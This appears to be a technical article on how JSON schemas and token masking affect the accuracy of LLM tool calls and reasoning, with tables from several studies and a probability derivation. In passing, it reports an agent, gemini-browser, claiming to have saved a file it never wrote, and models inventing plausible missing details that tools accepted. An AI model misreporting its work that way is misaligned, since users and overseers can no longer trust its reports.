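Allowing only addresses that earlier calls returned would block both. This makes the guess impossible, provided the schema also leaves the model another option, such as calling the directory. Xiong and colleagues observed that when a model recognised that another tool could supply a missing detail, it called that tool.

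### The wrong tool, the wrong order, or no call

Each tool has its own schema, and two tools may have the same one:

```json
{"name": "archive_event", "arguments": {"event_id": "evt_8841"}}
{"name": "delete_event", "arguments": {"event_id": "evt_8841"}}
```

If the user wanted the event archived, the second call is valid but destructive. Changing the argument schemas does not help. Anthropic recommends merging related operations into one tool with an `action` parameter, which it says reduces ambiguity. But an agent can still choose the wrong operation by passing a wrong `action` value of the right type. Because each action needs different arguments, merging also creates fields that can conflict. Merging can also hurt, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

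The schema of a single call has no place for the calls that should come before it. Surf, a desktop agent in Shao and colleagues' collection, sent commands to a terminal window that it had not yet opened. A developer can build the order into the arguments:

```json
"terminal_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^term_[0-9a-f]{8}$"}
```

If only `open_terminal` returns the identifier that `send_command` needs, an agent should call `open_terminal` first, but it can make up an eight-character string instead. The application can withhold `send_command` until a terminal exists, but it then has to track which tools make sense in each state, and in Anthropic's strict mode each change to the set of tools requires compiling again.

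When the agent makes no call, the schema has nothing to test. gemini-browser, another of the programs that Shao and colleagues examined, reported saving a file that it had not written. Forcing a call is becoming less available as a remedy, since Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject requests that force a tool. On the Claude models that accept such requests, a forced call skips the model's thinking. To prevent the opposite fault, a needless call, the developer must let the model reply without calling a tool or give it a tool that only asks the user a question.

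### When the schema excludes the right answer

Tightening a schema past the union of right calls has a specific danger. Take a calendar that offers only two lengths of meeting:

```json
"duration_minutes": {"type": "integer", "enum": [30, 60]}
```

If a user asks for 45 minutes, $R(c) \cap S$ is empty, so every valid call is wrong. Without strict mode, the model would probably write 45, the validator would reject it, and the agent could tell the user which lengths are available. In strict mode, the mask blocks 45, so if the model still makes the call, it must write 30 or 60. The tool then books a meeting of the wrong length and returns a confirmation.

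For such cases, OpenAI suggests adding instructions to the prompt, for example telling the model to return empty parameters when the input does not fit. The schema has to permit the empty value, or the mask will block that too. A common solution is to add an "other" value to each list, with a free-text field beside it, but then the tool must handle free text again.

LaVague, a web agent, had an overly strict check in its program, not in a JSON schema. The check blocked a click on a page element because something covered the element's centre point, although other parts were exposed and clicking them would have worked.

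Errors in the schema are worse, because the mask enforces them too. In one experiment, Xiong and colleagues gave models a tool description with wrong data types. Between 20.5% and 24% of test cases then had a value that broke the tool's true specification, compared with at most 7.3% under any other change. Those models could still ignore the wrong types, but strict mode would have forced them to use them.

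### Fifteen ways to disturb the inputs

Xiong and colleagues built their taxonomy from runs of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to call web services. Three annotators sorted the faulty arguments until they agreed almost perfectly on five categories. The last column is a judgement of how well a schema check would catch these errors.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Could a schema exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
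| Missing information | The call omits something the task needs | No country for Alex | Only if the field is always required |
| Redundant information | The call includes a setting the user did not ask for | A filter for US jobs | No |
| Hallucinated name | The argument does not exist | `page_size` for a tool without it | Yes |
| Task deviation | The value does not fit the request | Region "US" for Australia | Rarely |
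| Specification mismatch | Wrong type, range or format | "Australia" where the tool wants "AU" | Yes, if the schema contains the rule |

To look for causes, the researchers then repeated 600 runs from each of four models with one input changed, using the original correct behaviour as the reference. Six changes affected the tool's documentation: removing the descriptions of required parameters, removing the examples, substituting descriptions from unrelated tools, declaring wrong types, swapping two descriptions, and reordering them. Four affected the user's request: deleting its first detail, deleting its last, replacing details with complicated phrases, and adding distracting text. The last five affected what tools returned: making the field names meaningless, adding a prefix to identifiers, rewriting the names in camel case, rewriting them with underscores, and corrupting the JSON.

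The table gives the lowest and highest failure rate among the four models for five of the changes.

| Change | Task deviation | Specification mismatch | Hallucinated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the first detail of the request | 42–58% | 1.3–3.0% | 0–1.3% |
| Replace details with complicated phrases | 17–28% | 3.2–5.8% | 0–1.7% |
| Declare wrong types | 14–49% | 20.5–24% | 0–2.2% |
| Swap two parameter descriptions | 6.5–22% | 0.5–3.0% | 0–3.7% |
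| Write result field names with underscores | 0.8–19% | 0–2.5% | 0–1.5% |

Deleting one detail from the request made about half the runs deviate but barely changed the number of errors that a schema catches. GPT-4o-mini deviated in 51% of runs, yet 98% of its calls to the services succeeded. The models filled in the missing detail with something plausible, and the tools accepted it.

The deviation rates need discounting, though, because a model that never received the deleted detail can match the reference only by luck or by finding the detail elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini also deviated in 19% of cases when only the style of field names in the results changed, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may ask the user more often. The contrast between the columns still holds, because hallucinated names stayed rare however the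 researchers changed the inputs. The researchers attribute that error to the models' training.

More than half of the failed cases showed several kinds of failure, so fixing the one a schema catches would often leave another.

### Failures in software that operates a screen

In an October 2026 study of agents that work through a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows and buttons that people use, Shao and colleagues examined 40 open-source applications. They confirmed 99 defects from about 2,000 issue reports, then reproduced the same mistakes in the other applications, which brought the total to 335 failures in 11 patterns.

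Of the 335, 119 produced wrong behaviour with no crash or error to signal it. Three patterns, with 82 failures between them, concern the step from the model's output to the action:

- **Tool schema mismatch** affected 63% of the applications. Often the program was too rigid: one parser crashed on `x=331 y=79` because it expected a comma.
- **Parameter semantics errors** affected 25%. The call fits the schema, and the program then changes its meaning, as with the 500-pixel scroll.
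- **Missing preconditions** affected 33%. The call is well formed, but the terminal, window or virtual machine that it needs is not ready.

These percentages count applications with at least one such defect, so they are a poor guide to how often calls go wrong in use. The search for copies of known mistakes also favours patterns that are easy to recognise. Still, the study shows that ordinary program code can turn a valid call into a wrong action even when the model is not at fault.

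Shao and colleagues also wrote a program that searches an application's source code for missing checks. In 20 further applications, the program found 86 of 112 real defects and raised 64 false alarms. It found every schema mismatch and parameter semantics error, where the missing check belongs next to the faulty code. It did worse on preconditions, because the relevant code may be spread over several files.

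### A parallel from programming languages

Like a tool call that satisfies its schema, a program can pass every type check and still do the wrong thing. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, used type rules to constrain models writing TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. In their tests of open-weight models, 94% of compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, so enforcing a grammar alone could prevent few of them.

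Their method tracks the variables that the program has declared and accepts a candidate token only if some continuation would still be well typed. After `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and the function needs a string, it rejects the closing bracket and allows `.toString()`. This checks far more than a JSON schema does. The nearest equivalent in tool calling is a schema that the application rebuilds as the conversation goes on.

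The table shows the results for four of the six models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests.

| Model | Compilation errors, unconstrained | Compilation errors, type-constrained | Passed tests, unconstrained | Passed tests, type-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
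| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Across all six models and two problem sets, type checking removed more than half of compilation errors. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% in relative terms when models wrote programs from descriptions, and by 5.0% when they translated them from another language.

The gain is small mainly because few programs had failed to compile. The repaired programs were usually right: 17 of 26 for Gemma 2 27B and 15 of 21 for Qwen2.5 32B. When the task was to repair programs that did not compile, so that every case began with an error the method could address, correctness rose by 37%. Similarly, the gain from schema checks on tool calls is limited by the share of errors that a schema can catch.

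Mündler and colleagues constrained only the programs that had failed to compile without help, in order to imitate a tool that covers the whole language. Their figures therefore leave out any harm to programs that already compiled. They did find another kind of harm, in which the constraint blocked a real mistake but the model could not recover and write a working program. CodeLlama was prevented from calling `.sort` on a number, which has no such function, so it wrote `.toString` instead and then added one operation after another until it reached its length limit.

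## How token masking changes the answer a model gives

Masking restricts which outputs a model can write, so it can change the content of a tool call as well as its format. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the mask allows the right answer, masking cannot make that answer less likely. Accuracy can still fall if the mask removes something useful, such as the chance to reason before answering. Some measured losses fit neither case. In one, a small model's calendar calls all satisfied the schema, but about half were wrong.

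### Why an allowed answer cannot become less likely

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, derive this result. Suppose a model has read a prompt $x$ and written some reasoning $R$. Let $Y^* = (s^*_1, \dots, s^*_T)$ be the right answer as an exact sequence of tokens. Without a mask, the model writes it with probability

$$
P(Y^* \mid x, R) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s^*_t \mid x, R, s^*_{<t})
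$$

Call the combined probability of the allowed tokens at a step $Z_t$. The mask allows the right answer, so it removes none of its tokens, and the rescaling divides each one's probability by the $Z_t$ of its step:

$$
P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t} \;\geq\; P(Y^* \mid x, R)
$$

Each $Z_t$ is a sum of probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so dividing by their product cannot lower the result. If the mask removes any token the model might have written at some step of the right answer, that answer becomes strictly more likely.

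In the earlier example of the 30-minute meeting, the model's own probabilities for `30`, the closing brace and the end of the output multiply to 0.07. The allowed tokens at those steps have total probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70, which multiply to 0.11. Dividing 0.07 by 0.11 gives the 63% in that example. Wrong but valid answers also become more likely, and all of the added probability comes from invalid outputs.

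The result depends on these assumptions:

- **Same prompt.** Both runs use the same text, including the tool declarations.
- **Same reasoning.** The mask applies only to the answer, after the model has written $R$.
- **The right answer is allowed.** The grammar has to admit the exact string, including its field order and spacing.
- **No dead ends.** At every step, at least one allowed token has a probability above zero.
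- **Plain sampling.** The software draws from the model's full distribution.

Many services break the last assumption by discarding unlikely tokens before drawing one. Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 50%, the right one 20%, and many forbidden tokens share the other 30%. The software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 60%. Without a mask, it keeps the wrong token and the right one, and draws the right one 29% of the time. With the mask, the wrong token's probability rises to 71%, which passes 60% by itself, so the software keeps only that token and never draws the right one.

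A tighter mask makes the $Z_t$ smaller and the gain larger, as long as it still allows the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names. With no mask, Llama 3 8B solved 53.6% of the puzzles when it reasoned freely and then wrote its answer in JSON. A mask that enforced JSON but allowed any string as the answer left the figure at 53.6%, and one that also required the answer to be exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%.

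In another test, four models had to label film reviews as positive or negative, but the mask blocked those two words and allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Even with the substitutes counted as correct, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%.

### How accuracy can still fall

Take a model that starts with reasoning 90% of the time and is then right 90% of the time. Otherwise it answers at once and is right 40% of the time. The application accepts only a JSON object, with nothing before it. (The numbers are invented.)

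| How the model starts | Share of outputs | Right answers, as a share of all outputs | Does the parser accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 90% | 81% | No |
| With the JSON object | 10% | 4% | Yes |

Without a mask, the application receives a correct, parseable answer 4% of the time. A mask that allows only the JSON object removes the 90% of outputs that begin with reasoning. The tokens allowed at the first step have a total probability $Z_1$ of 0.10. Renormalizing divides by $Z_1$, so the rate of correct, parseable answers rises from 4% to 0.04 / 0.10 = 40%.

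A person reading the unmasked outputs would have found the right answer in 85% of them, so by that measure the mask cut accuracy to 40%. Whether masking helped depends on whether the application could have read the answers the mask removed.

In Ray's experiments on two-step arithmetic problems, three models of at most 1.7 billion parameters gave the right answer 32.2% of the time when the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced the schema. However, only 3.3% of outputs were both right and in a form the program could use. With the schema enforced by token masking, all outputs were valid, but only 5.3% were right. Masking therefore slightly increased the share of right answers that a strict program could use, but removed most of those that a more tolerant program could have recovered.

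The same distinction explains the largest gains that Nguyen and colleagues report. On grade-school maths problems, Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 0% to 86.7% once they enforced the JSON format and restricted the answer to a number. Only 0.2% of its unconstrained outputs had parsed. Common causes of parsing failures in the study included an explanation written before the JSON and a Markdown code fence around it. Many applications strip code fences, so they would already have recovered some of those answers. Qwen3.5-4B, whose unconstrained outputs parsed 98.6% of the time, gained only 1.8 points.

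Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that if an answer inside a code fence counts as correct, the schema has to allow the fence. Otherwise, the mask excludes a correct answer and the derivation no longer applies.

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) shows how much token masking can affect an agent's choice of tool. The paper tested three Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters on 200 requests that needed one of ten tools and 200 that needed none. Each request used the same prompt under three conditions: up to 256 tokens of free text, free text that stopped after one line, and one line under a mask that allowed only the tool names and "None".

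For the smallest model, the mask cut correct refusals on the English requests from 59.0% to 35.5%, compared with the unmasked single line, and raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0%. The fall in refusals is compatible with the derivation, even though "None" was available throughout, because the scorer could accept refusals that the mask would block. The scorer accepted any line containing "None" that did not name a tool first, while the mask allowed only "None" or a tool name. For example, the scorer would count "The answer is None" as right, but the mask would block it at the first word.

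On the Korean requests, stopping after one line lowered the same model's rate of correct refusals by 20.0 points, and adding the mask raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have shown a 0.5-point drop and missed both effects. Across all the models, the mask turned 698 wrong refusals into right ones, 545 of which had previously contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the mask repairs the output without improving the model's judgement.

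A grammar can also prevent tool calls altogether. Lee cites work by Li and colleagues in which applying a JSON schema to the whole reply blocked the bracket that opens a tool-call tag, so the open-weight models could not call any tool.

### Masking that does not look ahead

A token mask doesn't account for what a model is likely to write after each allowed token, so it can change which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose a user asks for an hour's meeting, the duration field allows only 15, 30, 60 and 180, and the model writes numbers one digit at a time. The model has a 60% chance of starting with `1`, nearly always to write "1 hour", and a 40% chance of starting with `6`, to write 60. If it starts with `1`, the mask allows it to finish only with 15 or 180, and both are wrong.

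The mask allows the `1` because 15 and 180 begin with it. It then blocks the space before "hour", leaving only `5` and `8`. If the model gave each a probability of 1%, the mask raises both to 50%. The agent now books 60 minutes 40% of the time, 15 minutes 30% of the time and 180 minutes 30% of the time.

The right answer is no less likely with masking than without it, as the derivation requires, but the wrong calls are now valid, so the calendar accepts them without returning an error.

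Choosing among complete valid outputs in proportion to the model's own probabilities would largely avoid this. In the example, 60 had a probability of 0.40, while 15 and 180 had 0.006 each. The three total 0.412, so 60 would be chosen about 97% of the time (0.40 / 0.412). *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes in a remark that sampling under a mask does not in general match the model's distribution over valid outputs.

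*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses strings of five binary digits to illustrate how masking can change a model's output. Its grammar allows any string that starts with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0, which makes 17 valid strings. A model with no preference between 0 and 1 gives each valid string the same probability, so 00000 should come up once in 17 times. Under a mask, the model picks 0 first half the time, and every later digit then has to be 0, so 00000 comes up half the time.

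**Grammar-aligned decoding** tries to correct this by multiplying each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from that token without masking, would produce a valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance "expected future grammaticality". In the meeting example, this chance is close to 100% after `6` and 2% after `1`. Computing it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation.

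An algorithm called ASAp approaches the right distribution by trial and error. It samples an output, and if the output is invalid, it records the failure, subtracts that output's probability from the model's distribution and samples again. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that this works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but is slow when there are many errors, since ASAp has to discover each one separately. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes two alternatives that also converge on the right distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of partial outputs and resamples them at intervals, which uses more memory. Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly rewrites a complete output from some point onward.

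Özgü and colleagues train a small predictor before generation. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and label every token by whether its output ended up valid. The predictor learns to estimate the chance of a valid output from the parser's position in the grammar, the partly written word and the candidate token. During generation, the software adjusts the probabilities of the allowed tokens by that estimate. The resulting distributions were roughly four to five times closer to the target than those from plain masking, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with plain masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

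These figures measure closeness to the model's own preferences, which may be wrong. Grammar-aligned decoding would also not help the model that reasons 90% of the time, because the grammar forbids that reasoning and looking ahead only helps the model choose among the outputs that are allowed. Those valid outputs have a total probability of 10%, and 4 points of that are right, so even a perfect correction would give the right answer only 40% of the time.

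### The projection tax

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, propose a measure of how far masking moves a model from what it would otherwise write. They call the total probability of the allowed tokens at a step the feasible mass, which is the same quantity as $Z_t$. The KL divergence that masking causes at that step is $\log(1/Z_t)$, and the "projection tax" is the expected sum over the whole output:

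$$
\text{projection tax} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{Z_t}\right]
$$

For the output `30}` in the calendar example, the sum is $\log(1/0.11)$, or about 2.2. If the model would have begun a JSON object only 1% of the time, forcing the opening brace adds about 4.6 to the sum.

The tax and the derivation use the same product of $Z_t$ but support opposite interpretations of it. A small product means that the mask has changed the distribution a great deal, but also that it has made the right answer much more likely, if it allows that answer. A large tax may come from forcing a brace the model would not have written, which may be harmless, or from blocking an explanation the model needed.

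Reddy and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm from masking. If each output receives a score between 0 and 1, the expected score can fall by at most the square root of half the tax. Once the tax reaches 2, this limit is uninformative, because the score can't fall by more than 1 anyway. A single forced brace can push the tax above 2. Their strict scoring gives invalid outputs zero, and under that rule the derivation shows that masking cannot lower the score when the prompt is the same.

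The tax is still useful as a warning sign. Lee measured the share of the first token's probability that fell on tokens the mask would forbid. Below about 48%, this share did not predict any loss of accuracy, and above that the loss rose steeply. A developer with access to token probabilities could log this share and look for calls in which the model would probably have written something else without the mask.

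### Answers that need working out

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a restrictive grammar can make some problems unsolvable for a model. Suppose a model must say whether a route exists from one point to another in a network of one-way links, and the grammar allows only "yes" or "no". The model then has to answer in a single step. Earlier work showed that a model with a fixed number of layers can compute in one step only what a circuit of fixed depth can. Theorists widely believe that such circuits cannot solve the route problem for networks of every size.

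A model that can write intermediate steps does not have this limit. For any procedure a computer can carry out, some model with a fixed number of layers can simulate it by writing down one step after another. This shows that such a model exists, but not that a particular model reasons well when it has room to write the steps.

The proof covers only grammars with a finite number of outputs, and Banerjee and colleagues leave the infinite case open. A schema with an unrestricted string field allows infinitely many outputs, and the model could write its working there. So the theorem applies to a tool whose arguments all come from short lists of permitted values, but not directly to the calendar tool, which accepts any string as the attendee.

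Their argument is compatible with the derivation by Nguyen and colleagues, which holds the reasoning fixed. When a mask also restricts the reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues find that it could help or hurt, since it may remove good reasoning, bad reasoning or some of each. They tested one such restriction by making models begin with "Let's think step by step". It generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition maths by 6.6 points.

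Banerjee and colleagues propose fixing this by replacing a grammar $G$ with a larger one, $G_a \rightarrow R\,G$, in which $R$ covers the model's reasoning and $G$ covers the final answer. The program can then discard everything before the answer and still receive a valid object.

### The Constraint Tax experiments

Ray measured how enforcing a schema affects models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. He defines the constraint tax as baseline accuracy minus accuracy with the schema enforced, on the same problems. When the schema improves accuracy, he records the tax as zero.

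The main experiment ran three models on 1,000 problems each. With a prompt that asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% of answers were right. With a minimal answer schema enforced, nearly all outputs were valid, but only 11.0% of answers were right. The share of outputs that were both valid and right fell slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%. Valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, so a program that monitored only parsing errors would have reported a large improvement.

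Token masking lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's answer accuracy by 20.0 points and the larger Qwen2.5-3B's from 39.0% to 23.7%. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate, because its output without the schema was often malformed.

The calendar experiment is harder to explain. Ray gave 200 requests for meetings to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which always produced a schema-valid call, with or without enforcement.

| Result | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
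|---|---|---|
| Schema-valid calls | 200 | 200 |
| Correct calls | 183 (91.5%) | 96 (48.0%) |
| Only the duration wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several fields wrong | 2 | 2 |

All 104 failures under the schema included a wrong duration. The 43.5-point drop has a 95% interval of 36 to 51 points, so chance is not a plausible cause.

Ray suggests that a small model has little capacity to spare, so formatting competes with solving the task. That does not explain the calendar result well, because the model wrote the same kind of object in both runs, with no space to work through the problem in either. Formatting should have used about the same capacity each time.

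### What could explain the calendar result

The derivation rules out a loss of this size if masking was the only difference between the two runs. Every unconstrained call, including the correct ones, satisfied the schema, so masking should have left the correct calls at least as likely as before.

Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most likely token. If the mask allows the whole free output, the most likely token at each step is still the most likely, so the output cannot change. Banerjee and colleagues treat this as a property of any sound constrained decoder. A mask that allowed all 200 free calls would therefore have reproduced the 183 correct ones under greedy decoding. Ray does not state the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, but it makes little difference here because a mask that allows everything the model tends to write removes almost nothing.

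Something else must have differed between the runs. There are four candidates.

Ray's published template names the tool but none of its six argument fields. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is very unlikely to guess names such as `duration_minutes` and `start_time` correctly in all 200 calls, so the run without enforcement probably used a prompt that listed the fields or included an example. If the enforced run used the template as published, the two runs had different prompts, and comparing them does not isolate the effect of the mask.

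The schema lists the fields in the order title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic, while the prompt template mentions duration first, then attendee, topic, date and time. If the model's unmasked calls followed the prompt's order and the decoder enforced the schema's order, as constrained decoders often do, the mask would have excluded all of those calls even though each was valid. The model would also have had to write the duration directly after a clock time, which might explain why the errors occurred in that field. Ray does not report the order in which the model wrote the fields.

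A grammar may require compact JSON, without the whitespace the model would otherwise write, such as a space after each colon or a new line for each field. A validator ignores the difference, but it changes the tokens in the model's input just before the model writes the number. Ray does not report this either.

Ray repeated part of the main experiment on two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. The results agreed for the Qwen models but not for SmolLM2. He repeated only the minimal answer schema, not the calendar schema, which has an integer field with a minimum value, so a fault in how the software handles that field would not have shown up.

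A program could settle most of this by checking, token by token, whether the mask would have allowed each call recorded in the free run. If the mask blocks many of the calls, the grammar is narrower than the schema, and the blocked tokens show where. If the mask allows them all and the prompts match, a different output under greedy decoding points to a fault in the software.

Two other results conflict with the derivation in the same way. On a puzzle about tracking objects, 98.7% of the unconstrained outputs were valid, but enforcing the schema cut correct, usable answers from 29.0% to 16.5%. Qwen2.5-3B lost 15.3 points on the same measure. Ray's figures are good evidence that enforcing a schema in a particular setup can make a small model's calls much worse, but weak evidence that masking itself caused the damage. Developers should compare correct calls with and without enforcement.

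### Reason first, format after

Three methods let the model work in free text before the mask applies.

**CRANE** switches the mask on and off within one output. The prompt includes examples and an instruction to put mathematical expressions between `<<` and `>>`. The model writes freely until it produces `<<`. The mask then applies until the model writes `>>`, after which the model writes freely again. If the model never writes `<<`, nothing enforces the format.

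**Draft-conditioned constrained decoding**, the method of Reddy and colleagues, first has the model answer in free text. In a second pass, the model receives the question and its draft, and writes the final object under the mask. With the answer already in its input, the model is much more likely to write the required braces and field names on its own, so the mask changes less. The software can also produce several drafts and keep the final output with the highest feasible mass.

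**Trigger-token switching** does the same in one pass. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the group behind the derivation, the model writes until it produces a chosen token, and the mask applies to what follows. The first version used either an opening brace or the end-of-output token as the trigger, but the brace often appeared in the middle of the reasoning and cut it short. Using only the end token raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on grade-school maths from 61.9% to 93.4%. The JSON adds about 5 to 20 tokens.

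The table compares each method with masking from the first token.

| Method | Model | Task | Mask from the start | Reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths with symbols for numbers | 29% | 38% |
| CRANE | Llama-3.1-8B | Translation into formal logic | 39.4% | 46.3% |
| Draft first | Llama-3.2-1B | Grade-school maths | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Draft first | Qwen2.5-14B | Grade-school maths | 86.4% | 95.2% |
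| Trigger token | Llama 3 8B | Grade-school maths | 48.9% | 77.9% |
| Trigger token | Qwen3-8B | Joining last letters | 78.4% | 74.0% |

Some of the gain from drafting comes from having more room to write rather than from the timing of the mask. On harder maths problems, drafting raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 15.0% to 38.2%, but only from 14.0% to 17.4% when Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of tokens. Most of that model's gain therefore came from the extra tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model kept a larger share of its gain, rising from 6.4% to 15.8% on an equal budget.

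Formatting a finished answer can also make it wrong. In Reddy and colleagues' tests of four models, the second pass preserved 73% to 84% of the drafts' correct answers and seldom corrected wrong ones. In one failure that Nguyen and colleagues list for the trigger method, the model's working ended with "$52,500", but the JSON object gave the answer as "52". The mask may have blocked the comma, so the model closed the field. The working was also wrong, but the same error could turn a correct figure into a valid but badly wrong argument.

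These three studies used maths, logic, classification and summarising tasks, not tool calls. Reddy and colleagues point out that methods such as CRANE become ordinary masking when the output has to be structured from its first token, as in a tool call. Drafting avoids this because the free text comes in a separate pass. Ray's only tool-call test of late formatting used ordinary code to convert the free calendar calls into the required object, so it necessarily kept their 91.5% score. His smaller study on four models did include a second step after free reasoning. In that study, late formatting got 40.7% of answers right, compared with 26.8% for the minimal answer schema and 36.5% for a schema with a rationale field.

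## Whether structured output lowers reasoning accuracy

Letting a model reason before it formats is worthwhile only if formatting during the reasoning lowers accuracy, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether it does. They measure the loss by comparing accuracy with free-form output and accuracy with a required format on the same questions. Most open-weight models lose several points on difficult problems, and most of that loss comes from asking for the format in the prompt, before any mask applies. Several newer commercial models lose little or nothing. Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths, science and logic questions. The loss can be much larger when a model has to write a tool call with no text before it. In one test, accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

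### The 2024 study and the reply to it

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three kinds of reasoning problem: grade-school maths (the GSM8K benchmark), joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects as people swap them. It also included four classification tasks, such as choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases. Each model answered in free text and under three kinds of format requirement. The loosest let the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second step. The next specified JSON, XML or YAML in the prompt, with a reasoning field and an answer field. The strictest used the providers' JSON mode. Most scores are averages over nine wordings of the prompt.

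| Model | Maths: free text | Maths: JSON requested | Maths: JSON mode | Last letters: free text | Last letters: JSON requested | Last letters: JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more. The two-step method scored almost the same as free text. On classification, stricter formats often improved accuracy. Gemini's accuracy at diagnosis rose from 41.6% in free text to 60.3% when the prompt requested JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode.

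At least for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the near-zero scores on the last-letter puzzle came from the order of the fields. In JSON mode, the model put the answer field before the reasoning field in every reply, so it wrote its four letters before doing any working.

Two other losses could come mostly from broken output rather than worse reasoning. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors are not the main factor, because GPT-3.5 and Gemini made almost none. But Claude 3 Haiku's score on the maths problems fell from 86.5% to 23.4% with JSON requested, the largest loss they report in that setting, and 60% of its outputs failed to parse. It scored 87.0%, though, when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields. Llama 3 8B lost 26 points, and 23% of its outputs failed to parse.

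In November 2024 Will Kurt published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of .txt, a company that sells structured generation. He objected mainly that the prompts were not comparable and that the scoring depended on a second language model.

He showed a JSON-mode prompt that Tam and colleagues had given Llama 3 8B for the last-letter puzzle. It included the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but no description of a tool, no mention of JSON and no field names. The free-text prompt did specify the answer format.

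Kurt rescored one set of the free-text replies that Tam and colleagues had recorded, extracting the answers in three ways. A strict text pattern found the right answer in 35% of replies, Claude 3 Haiku (which Tam and colleagues had used) in 57%, and a handful of looser patterns in 61%. The replies were identical each time, so the choice of extraction method could make a 20-point accuracy loss from structured output appear or disappear. Tam and colleagues' appendix has larger gaps. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 43.7% on the maths problems when a strict pattern extracted its answers and 75.5% when a model did.

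Kurt reran the tests on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that named the JSON fields and included a worked example in the correct format.

| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt concludes that structured generation improves performance, but that is too strong for his results. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so a 4-point gain is six questions. The results do show that the drop to under 10% came from the set-up, because the same model reached 77% on the same test under an enforced JSON schema. The prompt also mattered more than the enforcement, since unconstrained JSON with Kurt's prompt (73%) beat structured plain text with the original prompt (68%).

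Tam and colleagues' later test of GPT-4o-mini supports the same conclusion. On the maths problems, the model scored 94.6% in free text, 87.2% with JSON requested and 91.7% with OpenAI's schema enforcement. On the last-letter task, it scored highest with enforcement, at 86.1% against 83.1% in free text. Most of these gaps are no larger than the variation between prompt wordings.

Other early tests also gave mixed results. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024), a programmer's benchmark prompted by the dispute, found that structured outputs lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on some tasks, while the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less clear. Schall and de Melo compared 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have only learned to continue text, and often hurt instruction-tuned models, the kind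 agents use, on generation tasks.

### Separating the request from the enforcement

Tam and colleagues changed the prompt and the decoder together, so their JSON-mode results cannot show which one lowered accuracy. Kurt held the prompt fixed but tested only one small model. *The Format Tax*, by Lee and colleagues, separated the two effects by comparing free-form answers, answers to a prompt that requested a format, and answers to that same prompt with a grammar enforced. The tests covered six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, four commercial models, and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). The reasoning tasks were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The formats put a reasoning field before the answer field, which avoids the 2024 fault of putting the answer first.

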